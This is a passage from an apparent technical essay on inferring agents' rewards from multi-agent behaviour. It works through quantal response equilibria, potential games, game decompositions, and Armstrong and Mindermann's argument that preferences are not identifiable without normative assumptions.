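In a QRE, every agent takes every action some of the time, so all the payoffs affect behaviour. They do so only through averages. Take two agents with policies μ(a|s) and ν(b|s), and hold the second agent's policy fixed. The first agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the value of action a is its average over the second agent's actions:

Q(s,a) = Σ_b ν(b|s) [R(s,a,b) + γE[V(s')]].

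With an entropy bonus of size λ, the same steps as for a single agent then give

Σ_b ν(b|s)R(s,a,b) = λ log μ(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')],

where the expectation on the right is also an average over b. This is the single-agent formula with an average reward on the left. It gives one equation for each of the agent's own actions, but the reward has an entry for each *joint* action.

For three agents with five actions each, the observer gets five equations per state for 125 entries, and one equation goes to solving for the unknown V(s). Noise therefore lets the observer measure four differences exactly, where a pure Nash equilibrium gave only four inequalities. The other 121 numbers per state remain undetermined.

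The Stag Hunt shows what the equations can and can't do. Let A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0, and suppose that hunter 1 is noisier, with λ = 2 against λ = 1 for hunter 2. In the QRE, hunter 1 hunts stag about 78% of the time and hunter 2 about 89%. An observer who knows both values of λ can work backwards. Write x for A − B, the gain from hunting stag when the partner does, and y for D − C, the gain from hunting hare when the partner does. Each hunter's log-odds, multiplied by his λ, must equal his average gain from choosing stag:

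- Hunter 1: 0.89x − 0.11y = 2 × log(0.78/0.22) = 2.53
- Hunter 2: 0.78x − 0.22y = 1 × log(0.89/0.11) = 2.09

The solution is x = 2.97 and y = 1.03, which matches the true values of 3 and 1 apart from rounding. This works only because the observer assumes that both hunters have the same payoff table. If each had his own x and y, there would be two equations for four unknowns. The different noise levels also matter, because the two equations would be identical if both hunters had the same λ and hunted stag equally often.

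Without a shared table, the game could again be of a different kind. Suppose that hunting stag earns each hunter 1 less than hunting hare when his partner hunts stag. When his partner hunts hare, hunting stag earns hunter 1 about 31 more than hunting hare, and hunter 2 about 13 more. Both equations still hold, so the observed frequencies of 78% and 89% are also a QRE of this game. But its pure Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one hunter hunts stag.

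In simulations on their Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards fitted to a QRE created no new pure equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards than those fitted to a Nash equilibrium. The hunting example suggests that this result depends partly on the range of rewards allowed. If all payoffs had to lie between −5 and 5, no gain could exceed 10, so the anti-coordination game above would not fit.

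They also favour the QRE because they take it to be unique, so that the observer need not ask which equilibrium the agents will play. It is unique if there is enough noise, but the Stag Hunt above has three QREs when λ = 0.25 for both hunters: they hunt stag almost always, 13% of the time or 3% of the time. The equations for inferring rewards hold at all three, but an observer who knew the rewards exactly could not predict from the rewards alone which one the hunters would reach.

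### More data about the same behaviour

The analysis so far assumes that the observer knows the agents' policies and the transition rules exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi also calculate how many samples are enough to estimate them, assuming that the observer can try any joint action in any state and see what happens next. For a pure Nash equilibrium, the number is at most of the order of

γ²R²_max |S| |A₁| ⋯ |A_n| / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²],

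ignoring logarithmic factors. |S| is the number of states, |Aᵢ| is the number of actions of agent i, R_max is the largest possible reward and ε is the Nash gap that the observer is willing to accept. The number of joint actions dominates in large groups. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million of them in every state.

For a QRE between two agents, the bound is also divided by Δ⁴, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action. Halving Δ raises the bound 16-fold, partly because a rare action has little weight in the average payoffs. If hunter 2 hunts hare 1% of the time, an error of 0.01 in hunter 1's average payoff could mean an error of 1 in his payoff when hunter 2 hunts hare.

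These bounds concern the feasible set as a whole. With enough samples, the estimated set contains a reward that works nearly as well as the true one, and every reward in it is close to a reward that fits the true equilibrium. But the bounds don't guarantee that the reward the observer chooses from the set will resemble the agents' true reward. All the games in the hunting table would remain in the set after any number of samples, because they all fit the exact behaviour.

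### Assuming how the agents' rewards are related

The shared payoff table made the Stag Hunt solvable because it made each hunter's behaviour evidence about the other's reward. Assuming that the hunters are opponents can have the same effect. Freihaut and Ramponi describe a concurrent paper, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), on zero-sum games with entropy bonuses. The paper assumes the payoffs are weighted sums of known features and gives a rank condition under which the observer can identify the weights.

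For a one-season game, the condition follows from the average-reward equation. The first player has m actions and the second has n, and their payoffs are Q(a,b) and −Q(a,b). Comparing each of the first player's other actions with a reference action removes V and leaves m − 1 equations. Doing the same for the second player gives n − 1 more. These equations are linear in the payoffs, so if d unknown weights determine the payoffs, the observer can identify the weights if and only if the m + n − 2 equations have rank d, which requires d to be at most m + n − 2.

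In a 3×3 game, that gives four equations for nine unknown payoffs. If Q(a,b) = α(a) − β(b), with α and β set to zero for each player's first action, only four unknowns remain, and the equations determine all of them. For example, if λ = 1 and the first player chooses the three actions 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, then α is 0, −0.69 and −0.69. The second player's frequencies give β in the same way.

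Having more equations than unknowns isn't always enough to identify the rewards, however. Rock-paper-scissors is also a 3×3 zero-sum game, and if a win is worth θ and a loss is worth −θ, it has only one unknown. But both players choose each action a third of the time whatever θ is. All four equations reduce to 0 = 0, so the observer can't infer θ, the size of the stakes.

Assuming a zero-sum game rules out a common goal in advance, and assuming that the agents share a payoff table rules out any difference in their tastes. The data can contradict such an assumption if the equations have no solution, but when a solution exists, it may reflect the assumption more than the agents. In the Stag Hunt, for example, any two hunters who hunt stag at different rates will yield shared values of x and y, even if their payoff tables differ.

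Another approach is to restrict how each agent's reward depends on the other agents' actions. Freihaut and Ramponi consider separable rewards, R(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b), where a is the agent's own action and b is the other agent's. For two agents with five actions each, this reduces the reward from 25 numbers per state to 9. Separable rewards suit situations where each agent's action changes the other's reward by an amount that doesn't depend on what the other does. In the fishing example, one boat's overfishing reduces the other's reward by 3 tonnes whatever the other does. Separable rewards don't suit the Stag Hunt, where hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner does it too.

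With separable rewards, the other agent's policy no longer affects the differences in immediate reward between the agent's own actions. If the observer sees the agent in two environments while the other agent follows the same policy in both, the R_B terms cancel and the two-environment test for single agents applies. The test recovers the agent's average reward up to a constant, and therefore the differences in R_A between its actions, but not how the total divides between R_A and R_B.

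### Watching an agent with different partners

An observer who can change the other agents' behaviour can avoid assumptions about the form of the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that a change in the opponent's policy can serve as a new environment, because it changes the transitions the agent faces. They prove that an agent's average reward can be identified up to a constant from its responses to two opponents, if the transitions differ enough and the average reward is the same against both. The second condition usually fails if the agent cares what its opponent does, because the average then changes with the opponent.

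Using the average-reward equation directly avoids this requirement. In a one-season game, suppose that the other agent has m actions and that the observer sees the first agent's responses μ₁, …, μ_m to m different policies ν₁, …, ν_m. Comparing action a with a reference action a₀ removes V and gives, for each policy j,

Σ_b νⱼ(b)[R(a,b) − R(a₀,b)] = λ log[μⱼ(a)/μⱼ(a₀)].

For each action a, this gives m equations in m unknowns, which are the differences in square brackets. If the policies are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have exactly one solution. The observer then knows how the agent compares its own actions with one another for *every* action the other agent could take.

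In the Stag Hunt, two partners are enough to determine x and y. Suppose a hunter with λ = 1 hunts stag 73% of the time with a partner who hunts stag 50% of the time, and 50% of the time with a partner who hunts stag 25% of the time. His equations are 0.5x − 0.5y = 1 and 0.25x − 0.75y = 0, so x = 3 and y = 1. This time the observer assumes nothing about the partners' rewards.

The partners need to hunt stag at clearly different rates. If the rates are 50% and 25%, an error of 0.1 in the first measurement changes x by 0.3. If the second partner's rate were 45%, the same error would change x by 1.1. The hunter also has to know how each partner tends to behave and treat that behaviour as fixed. If he is trying to teach his partner to hunt stag, his choices no longer reflect the payoffs of a single season.

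Larger groups require many more observations, because each agent's payoffs depend on the joint action of all the others. With three agents and five actions each, the other two have 25 joint actions, so the observer needs 25 independent policies for the pair. These determine 100 of an agent's 125 payoffs per state, compared with 4 from a single QRE.

The other 25 stay unknown no matter how many more policies the observer tries. Suppose we add to the reward a term f(b) that depends only on what the others do. It adds the same amount to R(a,b) and R(a₀,b), so it cancels out of every equation above. The agent therefore behaves the same however much it likes or dislikes what the others do, as long as its own choice doesn't influence their actions.

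For instance, adding 10 to the hunter's payoff whenever his partner hunts hare changes C from 0 to 10 and D from 1 to 11. But x and y are still 3 and 1, so he responds to every possible partner exactly as before. He is now best off when both hunt hare, rather than when both hunt stag. Since f can reverse which outcome an agent prefers, we can't determine from these observations which joint policy has the highest welfare either.

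The same term undermines a stronger result about separable rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi give a rank condition under which the observer would recover both R_A and R_B from the agent's responses to two different opponents, once R_B is set to zero for one of the opponent's actions. No game can meet this condition. Suppose that each opponent behaves the same way in every state, and add a bonus to R_B for one of the opponent's other actions. This raises the agent's average reward against each opponent by a constant, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If the opponents' behaviour varies by state, suitable changes to R_A and R_B in each state also leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

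Over several seasons, an agent may be able to influence the others through the state. If boat B overfishes only when the lake is full, skipper A can prevent this by depleting the lake himself. Whether he does so is evidence of how much he minds B's overfishing, although the observer may need to see him in more than one environment to distinguish this dislike from reward shaping. The observer still can't tell how he feels about things he can't influence at all, like the weather in the single-agent case.

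This explains why, in the first fishing example, the skipper who cares about the total catch was so hard to tell from the one with a distaste for overfishing worth 3 tonnes. Subtracting the second skipper's payoffs from the first's leaves 3 when B restrains and 4 when B overfishes, whatever A does. The difference is a term f(b), so on that lake the two skippers would respond identically to every way that B could fish. They would behave differently if A could influence B's choice. The skipper who cares about the total would give up at most 2 tonnes of his own catch to make B restrain, and the other would give up as many as 3.

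## Why a single collective reward fits the same behaviour

An observer can also try to explain the same behaviour with one collective reward for the whole group instead of a reward profile. In a single environment, some collective reward always fits, whatever the agents want. In a class of games called potential games, one collective reward still fits even when the observer changes how an agent's partners behave.

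### The joint action as one agent's action

A controller who steers both fishing boats faces a single-agent problem in which each action is a joint action, such as "A restrains and B overfishes". If the group always takes the same joint action in a given state, the controller can be assigned a reward of 1 for the observed joint action in each state and 0 for any other. The observed policy then receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). No policy can receive more, and a policy that departs from it in some state receives less from that state on, so the observed policy is the only optimal one.

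Noisy behaviour needs a different reward. If the joint policy π gives every joint action some probability, set

R(s,**a**) = λ log π(**a**|s).

This is the single-agent formula for R with V(s) = 0 in every state, so a controller with this reward and an entropy bonus of size λ behaves exactly as the group did.

Neither construction depends on how the agents reached their decisions, so both work even for rivals and for agents unaware of each other. In a single environment, therefore, no behaviour can refute the claim that *some* collective reward explains it, provided the policy depends only on the state. If the agents react to past events, the state must include those events. A particular collective reward can still be ruled out, as when two boats always overfish and so cannot be maximising their total catch.

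The selfish skippers each overfish 73% of the time, so each additional boat that overfishes multiplies the probability of the joint action by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the collective reward that fits this behaviour is, apart from a constant, the number of boats that overfish. The skippers behave like a fleet whose manager earns a bonus for each boat that overfishes.

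The same trick works on a lone person, since an observer can always claim that she wants to do exactly what she does. It is therefore no argument against group goals in particular, but it does mean that a good fit in one environment is no evidence for a group goal. It is reasonable to find a short, natural reward that fits, such as "total catch", more convincing than one that merely restates the policy. However, potential games also produce short, natural rewards that none of the agents has.

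Conversely, any joint policy that maximises a collective reward over all joint policies is a Nash equilibrium of separate agents who each have that reward as their own. If one agent could gain by changing its policy alone, the resulting joint policy would earn more than the maximum, which is impossible. The match is less exact with noise, as in the QRE of the two skippers with the net.

### What a second environment adds

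A collective reward can fail once the observer sees the group in two environments. Take two agents with three actions each, which makes nine joint actions, and five states. If the same reward R(s,**a**) explains both joint policies, π₁ and π₂, then

λ log π₁(**a**|s) + V₁(s) − γE₁[V₁(s')] = λ log π₂(**a**|s) + V₂(s) − γE₂[V₂(s')]

for every state and joint action. That is 45 equations in 10 unknowns, the values of the five states in each environment. For the lone fisher, the question was whether equations like these have only one solution. Here it is whether they have any. Adding the same constant to V₁ and V₂ changes nothing, so the unknowns can absorb at most nine of the 45 differences between the policies, and at least 36 conditions remain. Two unrelated joint policies would almost never satisfy them.

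Suppose two skippers, A and B, share a boat, and every morning each points to the northern or the southern fishing ground. Under the first arrangement the boat goes where A points, and under the second it goes where B points. A values a day in the north 2 units more than a day in the south, and B has the opposite preference. At λ = 1, when A decides, he points north 88% of the time, and B, whose choice has no effect, points each way half the time. When B decides, he points south 88% of the time, and A points each way half the time.

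Separate rewards explain both arrangements, but no fixed collective reward does. Pointing can't have a reward of its own, because each skipper points both ways equally often when the direction makes no difference. So a day in the north must be worth 2 units more to the pair than a day in the south to explain the first arrangement, and 2 units less to explain the second.

The failure depends on the reward staying fixed and the behaviour changing between arrangements. If the pair gives more weight to whoever is in charge, a collective reward that changes with the arrangement fits again, and the observer has to decide whether that still counts as one goal. If A had always pointed north and B always south, even when pointing had no effect, a reward of 1 for that pair of actions would have fitted both arrangements, although the boat would have gone to different places.

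Separate rewards are much harder to refute than a collective reward. In the case with five states and nine joint actions, each agent's reward has 45 entries, but its behaviour gives only 15 equations per environment, one for each of its own three actions in each state. Two environments yield 30 equations for 55 unknowns (45 rewards and 10 values), and these equations have a solution whenever the other agent's policy differs between the environments in every state. The equations don't outnumber the unknowns until there are five environments, which give 75 equations for 70 unknowns. So if the collective reward fails and separate rewards fit, the observer has learned that the group has no fixed collective reward, but little about what the individuals want, because separate rewards would have fitted almost any behaviour.

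### Selfish agents who look like a team

Both constructions of a collective reward started from the observed behaviour. In a potential game, a collective reward follows from the agents' payoffs, before anyone has acted. Monderer and Shapley introduced these games in 1996. A potential function Φ assigns one number to each joint action so that, whenever an agent i changes its action alone,

Rⁱ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Rⁱ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

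Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. Rearranging the equation shows that Rⁱ − Φ stays the same when i changes its action. The difference can depend only on what the others do, so

Rⁱ(**a**) = Φ(**a**) + fᵢ(a₋ᵢ).

The last term is the same kind of term as the f(b) that kept the skippers' feelings about each other hidden.

In a selfish group, each agent i has the reward Rⁱ, while in a team all members have the reward Φ. Whatever the others do, and even if they act at random, an agent gains exactly as much by switching actions in one group as in the other. A Nash equilibrium requires that nobody gains by switching, so the two groups have the same Nash equilibria. A QRE depends on the same gains, averaged over what the others do, so the two groups also have the same QREs at every noise level.

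This equivalence is much stronger than the fit in a single environment. The selfish agent and the team member respond identically to every possible partner, so watching them with varied partners doesn't tell them apart. Removing an action or penalizing one agent for using it doesn't either, since the penalty changes that agent's incentives by the same amount in both groups.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Each of two prisoners gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. Setting Φ to zero for mutual cooperation determines its other values. The first prisoner to defect gains 5 − 3 = 2, so Φ is 2 when one defects. The second then gains 1 − 0 = 1, so Φ is 3 when both defect.

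| Joint action | Payoffs to A and B | Potential | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Only A defects | 5, 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Only B defects | 0, 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 |

Two selfish defectors therefore look like a team that wants mutual defection. The potential Φ and the welfare rank the outcomes in opposite order, so an observer who took Φ for the prisoners' common good because it fits their behaviour would rank the outcomes backwards. Φ omits fᵢ, the part of each prisoner's payoff that is 3 when the other cooperates and −2 when the other defects. The other's cooperation raises this part by 5, but the prisoner's own choice doesn't reveal that benefit.

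With λ = 1, each prisoner defects 77% of the time in the QRE, whether he is selfish or shares the reward Φ. A noisy controller with the reward Φ would behave slightly differently, because it would not choose the two actions independently. This difference disappears if the prisoners take turns to revise their actions, as in the LSBRE that MA-AIRL assumes. A prisoner who revises chooses between his two actions with odds exp(ΔΦ/λ), where ΔΦ is the difference in the potential Φ between the resulting joint actions. In the long run, each joint action then has a probability proportional to exp(Φ/λ), as it does under the controller. At λ = 1, whether the prisoners are selfish, share Φ or are run by one controller, both defect 56% of the time, exactly one defects 41% of the time, and both cooperate 3% of the time.

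### What an oligopoly maximises

A monopolist maximises its profit, and a perfectly competitive industry behaves as if it were maximising social welfare, which counts consumers as well as firms. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asks whether a few firms that compete strategically also behave as if they were maximising something. She derives necessary and sufficient conditions for their Nash equilibria to be observationally equivalent to a single optimisation problem.

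The simplest case is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Let the price be 15 − Q, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost 3 to make. Firm i's profit is then qᵢ(12 − Q). For two firms, the potential is

Φ = 12Q − Q²/2 − (q₁² + q₂²)/2.

The derivatives of Φ and firm 1's profit with respect to q₁ are both 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, so firm 1 always has the same incentive to change its output under either.

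| Outcome | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest joint profit | 3 | 18 | 45 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 16 | 48 |
| Price equal to cost | 6 | 0 | 36 |

The formula also gives the answer to Slade's question for this market. If n firms share the output equally, the potential becomes 12Q − ½(1 + 1/n)Q². With one firm this is 12Q − Q², the monopolist's profit. As n grows it approaches 12Q − ½Q², the firms' profits plus the consumers' gain. An oligopoly maximises something between the two. An observer who inferred a collective reward from the firms' output might conclude that the industry cares somewhat about its customers, and more as firms enter, although each firm cares only about its own profit.

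A Nash equilibrium need not maximise the potential, because a simultaneous change by several firms might raise it. Slade shows that equilibria that don't maximise it are generically unstable. Suppose two firms are in equilibrium and each cuts its output by 1.5 units for every unit its rival adds. If one firm produces a unit too much, the other cuts 1.5 units, the first then adds 2.25, and they move further from the equilibrium with each response. The equilibria that survive small disturbances tend to be ones that a team maximising Φ could also have chosen. Finding a group at a stable maximum of some function is therefore poor evidence that its members planned together.

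Data can still refute the idea that a group is playing a potential game. Krishnamurthy describes a test for an observer who varies the prices that agents face. In observation k, the price vector is αₖ and each agent p spends its budget on a bundle βₖᵖ. The choices fit the Nash equilibrium of a game with a concave, increasing potential exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive weights wₖᵖ such that, for all observations k and s,

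φₛ − φₖ ≤ Σₚ wₖᵖ αₖ·(βₛᵖ − βₖᵖ).

Here φₖ is the value of the potential in observation k, and wₖᵖ is how much that value would rise if agent p had one more unit to spend. For N observations of P agents, solving a linear program with N² constraints and (P + 1)N variables determines whether such numbers exist.

For an example of choices that fail, suppose two goods have prices 1 and 2, and both agents buy one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2). This costs each agent 5, although (2, 1) would have cost 4. When the prices are reversed, both agents buy (2, 1) for 5, although (1, 2) would have cost 4. Applying the inequality in both directions and adding the results gives the contradiction that zero is no greater than a negative number, so no potential of this kind fits. A general game could still explain the choices, because agent A might prefer (1, 2) when B has (1, 2), and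 (2, 1) when B has (2, 1). Krishnamurthy notes that the conditions for general games may always hold, in which case no data could refute them.

He suggests using the test to identify malicious agents that cooperate near a field of sensors, where harmless agents would choose their positions at random. Passing the test would distinguish purposeful agents from random ones, but it would not show that they cooperate. When the potential Φ is smooth and strictly concave, the Nash equilibrium is also its unique joint maximum, so selfish agents and a single controller with reward Φ and the same budgets would both pass.

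### Which games have a potential

An observer who knows the payoffs can check for a potential by following four-step cycles in which A changes its action, B changes its action, A changes back, and then B changes back. At each step, the observer records the gain to whoever moved. A potential Φ exists if and only if these gains sum to zero around every such cycle. If Φ exists, the sum must be zero because each gain equals the change in Φ, which returns to its starting value at the end of the cycle.

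For the other direction, take two agents and a reference joint action (a₀, b₀). Define Φ(a,b) as A's gain from moving from a₀ to a while B stays at b₀, plus B's gain from then moving from b₀ to b. By construction, changes in Φ match B's unilateral gains. If A moves from a to a′ while B plays b, the change in Φ combines A's gain from the same move at b₀ with B's gains from moving between b₀ and b. The condition on the cycle through b₀, b, a and a′ makes this change equal to A's actual gain at b. With more agents, the same condition applies to each pair while the others' actions stay fixed.

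In the Prisoner's Dilemma, starting from mutual cooperation, A gains 2 by defecting, and B then gains 1 by defecting too. A loses 1 by going back to cooperation, and B loses 2 by doing the same. These changes sum to zero. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and A wins 1 from B if the coins match and loses 1 to B if they don't. If both start with heads, B gains 2 by switching to tails, A gains 2 by switching to tails, B gains 2 by switching back to heads, and A gains 2 by switching back too. These changes sum to 8, so the game has no potential, because no function can keep rising around a loop and return to its starting value.

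A collective reward that is the same for every outcome fits equilibrium play in matching pennies. Each player shows heads half the time, as two agents with no preferences could. An observer can distinguish the two cases by changing how one player behaves. If B starts to show heads more often, A, who wins by matching, does too, whereas an agent with no preferences would continue as before.

Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives another test. He splits a game into components, one for each set of "active" players whose choices affect payoffs in that component. The game has a potential if and only if all the active players in each component have identical payoffs. These shared payoffs then add up to the potential. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because the part of each payoff that depends on the combination of actions is −¼ for both prisoners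 when their actions match and ¼ for both when they differ. Matching pennies fails the test because that part is 1 for A and −1 for B when the coins match.

Most games fall somewhere between these two. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) split any finite game into three parts. They draw a graph with a node for each joint action and a link for each change by a single agent, and label each link with that agent's gain.

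- The potential part contains the gains that come from a single function Φ, chosen so that its differences fit the labels as closely as possible in the least-squares sense.
- The harmonic part contains the gains that circulate. From any joint action, the gains and losses available through unilateral changes cancel out.
- The nonstrategic part contains the terms fᵢ(a₋ᵢ), which affect no link at all.

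Matching pennies is purely harmonic, while the Prisoner's Dilemma has no harmonic part. Candogan and colleagues describe the potential part as common interest and the harmonic part as conflict, but this is true only of the incentives to deviate. The prisoners' conflict lies in the nonstrategic part. Candogan and colleagues also show that changing the nonstrategic part alone can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto efficient outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing fᵢ and giving both prisoners Φ itself does this. Mutual defection becomes the best outcome for both, and their behaviour stays the same.

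Their version of rock-paper-scissors, in which different wins have different stakes, shows that a game can have a potential part even when one player's gain is always the other's loss. If rock beating scissors is worth 6 and the other two wins are worth 3, the potential part gives a player 1 for playing rock, 0 for paper and −1 for scissors, because rock has the highest average payoff and scissors the lowest.

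Another of their examples has three drivers, s, d₁ and d₂, who each choose one of two roads. Driver s loses 2 for each other driver on the same road. When d₁ and d₂ share a road, d₁ loses 1 and d₂ gains 1. The decomposition gives a potential that falls by 1 for each driver who shares a road with s. If all three had this potential as their reward, d₁ and d₂ would avoid s, but in the actual game neither cares where s drives. The closest team description gives all three drivers s's goal at half strength and leaves out the chase between d₁ and d₂, which is entirely harmonic.

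A game between two agents with two actions each has eight payoffs. Three dimensions belong to the potential part, one to the harmonic part and four to the nonstrategic part. The game has an exact potential if its harmonic part is zero, which is a single condition. For ten agents with two actions each, the potential part has 1,023 dimensions, the harmonic part 4,097 and the nonstrategic part 5,120, so an exact potential requires 4,097 conditions. Payoffs drawn at random for a large group would almost never meet them. But payoffs in real groups are not random, and linear Cournot competition, for example, has an exact potential for any number of firms.

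An observer who allows agents small mistakes can't rule out a team reward just because the game lacks an exact potential. Candogan and colleagues prove that if no payoff differs by more than ε between two games, every Nash equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other, in which nobody can gain more than 2ε by deviating. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same decomposition to measure how close a game is to having a potential. The measure is zero for harmonic games.

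### Potential games with changing states

A Markov potential game needs one function of the agents' policies that changes by the same amount as an agent's long-run value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. This must hold from every starting state. Having a potential for each state's payoffs does not guarantee such a function, because an agent's actions may change the state and so affect the terms fᵢ later.

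Suppose prisoner A first decides whether the two will play the Prisoner's Dilemma at all. If he stays out, both get nothing. If he plays, he will defect. Each stage has a potential on its own, since the first has no payoffs and the second is the game in the table above. The payoffs to A and B from the whole sequence are as follows.

| | B would cooperate | B would defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
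| A stays out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At the start, A stays out and B is ready to cooperate. A gains 5 by playing, and B then gains 1 by defecting. A loses 1 by staying out again, and B then returns to cooperating, which changes nothing because they no longer play. The gains sum to 5 rather than zero, so the whole sequence has no potential. The 5 is the amount by which B's cooperation benefits A, which had been hidden in fᵢ.

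When each agent's reward Rⁱ equals Φ + fᵢ in every state, the game is a Markov potential game if no agent can change the long-run total of its own fᵢ by changing its policy. This condition holds when all agents have the same reward, because fᵢ is then zero, and when the state changes regardless of what the agents do, as the weather does. Slade's conditions cover both one-off games and games with states.

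These stricter conditions give the observer a chance to distinguish a selfish prisoner from one with the reward Φ. The two make the same choices within the game but different choices about whether to play it. A selfish prisoner would value a game against a cooperator 4 more than one against a defector, since his defection is worth 5 when B cooperates and 1 when B defects. A prisoner with the reward Φ would value it 1 less, since his defection is worth 2 when B cooperates and 3 when B defects.

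### Choosing among equilibria and changing course together

When a group has several equilibria, the one it settles in can also be some evidence. A controller who maximises the catch would never leave the skippers with the net in the south, where they catch half as much, but skippers acting separately could stay there indefinitely. The observer needs to know the catches from another source, though, because otherwise a collective reward for fishing in the south explains the choice just as well.

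Comparing similar groups reduces this dependence. Suppose that several fleets work identical lakes, and some settle in the north and others in the south. A single collective reward can explain this only if it is equal in the two places. The observer could pay a small bonus for meeting in the south. An indifferent controller would move a northern fleet there. Northern skippers who decide separately would stay, because a skipper who went south alone would catch nothing. A controller with a high cost of switching would also stay, so the observer would have to estimate that cost.

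The equilibrium that agents reach can also help distinguish maximising the potential from maximising welfare. In a Stag Hunt where hare always yields 3, and stag yields 4 if both hunt it and 0 otherwise, the potential is 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 when they differ. Selfish hunters who take turns revising their choices at λ = 1 both hunt hare about seven times as often as they both hunt stag, although each would prefer the latter. A pair planning for the highest welfare would usually hunt stag. A controller with the reward Φ would behave just like the selfish hunters, so hunting hare shows only that the pair are not jointly maximising their welfare. Where the potential is strictly concave, as in the Cournot example, there is only one equilibrium, so this kind of evidence is unavailable.

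Joint deviations are more informative, because they change what each agent receives from the others. If the two defecting prisoners were offered a binding contract to cooperate, a selfish prisoner would sign because his payoff would rise from 1 to 3, but a prisoner whose reward was Φ would refuse because Φ would fall from 3 to 0. If the two Cournot firms formed a cartel and each cut output from 4 to 3, each would gain 2, but the potential would fall from 48 to 45. Refusal is harder to interpret than acceptance, because selfish prisoners might also refuse a contract they don't expect anyone to enforce.

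The contract can also distinguish two prisoners who choose separately from one controller directing both. A controller gains nothing from an agreement between the prisoners because it could already make both cooperate. If the prisoners defect without a contract and cooperate once they can sign one, a single controller with a fixed reward for their joint actions cannot explain the change, unless signing is itself rewarding.

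## What the assumption of equilibrium contributes

An observer who infers a goal from behaviour always assumes a rule for how the agents turn rewards into actions, which the behaviour itself doesn't contain. For the boats that showed restraint in 88% of seasons, replacing a QRE with a noisy controller changed the inferred distaste for overfishing from 3 tonnes to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither more behavioural data nor a preference for simple explanations can supply the rule.

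### A reward and a rule, inferred together

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward, and the planner p is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

Their first premise is that behaviour reveals only the policy π, so every pair of a planner p and a reward R with p(R) = π fits equally well. Any reward fits under some planner, such as one that produces π whatever the reward. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching her in a new environment adds nothing. The second lake helped explain the lone fisher only because we assumed she planned the same way on both lakes.

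The second premise is that simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Three odd pairs are about as simple as any that fit:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
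- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

This is because applying the planner in the simplest pair that fits to its reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three odd pairs. Each odd pair is therefore at most those few lines longer than the simplest pair. A similar trick reverses any sensible explanation. Someone who competently pursues R behaves just like someone who wants −R but plans so perversely that she always achieves R, and the second description needs only two extra minus signs.

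The third premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the explanation we would accept as correct is more complex than the odd ones. A sensible account of a person has to state how strongly each bias affects her, and people disagree about which choices are irrational. Even without this premise, simplicity can't distinguish R from −R.

They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational. The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-letter name. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

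### The decision rule of a group

Armstrong and Mindermann write about a single person and don't extend their argument to groups, but its first premise carries over directly. If the planner maps a reward profile to a joint policy, it includes the solution concept, because it determines how the agents' actions combine as well as how competently each agent acts. Any reward profile then fits the observed behaviour under some planner.

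Common sense is enough to dismiss the rival explanations of one person's behaviour as absurd, but several explanations of a group's behaviour may be reasonable. Suppose that each skipper wants a large total catch and maximises his own reward. Or suppose that each wants only his own catch, but the fleet has a rule that every skipper must maximise the sum of all their rewards. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour on every lake. Written as programs, they differ only in whether the line that adds up the catches is part of the rewards or part of the rule, so neither is much simpler. Yet the common goal belongs to the skippers in the first description and to their organisation in the second.

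An observer could try to distinguish the two by watching a skipper who leaves the fleet. This works if he keeps the same reward function after leaving but stops following the rule, an assumption that his behavior inside the fleet can't confirm.

One reply is that observers can check their assumptions against other data. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so if the participants want the money, their behaviour reveals their decision rule. An observer can then use that rule where the rewards are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that "they want the money" and "they use the same rule elsewhere" are themselves normative assumptions. That is true, but these assumptions are easier to accept than an equilibrium taken for granted, and a failed prediction would count against them.

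The decision process itself is another source of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand instead of folding. She may want to win, and think from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his hand is even better. Both explanations fit her choice, but the steps by which she reached it would show which is true. Reading those steps requires knowing what each one represents, which is hard to work out for a brain. For a fleet, the equivalent might be a record of who gave orders to whom.

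### A game with known payoffs

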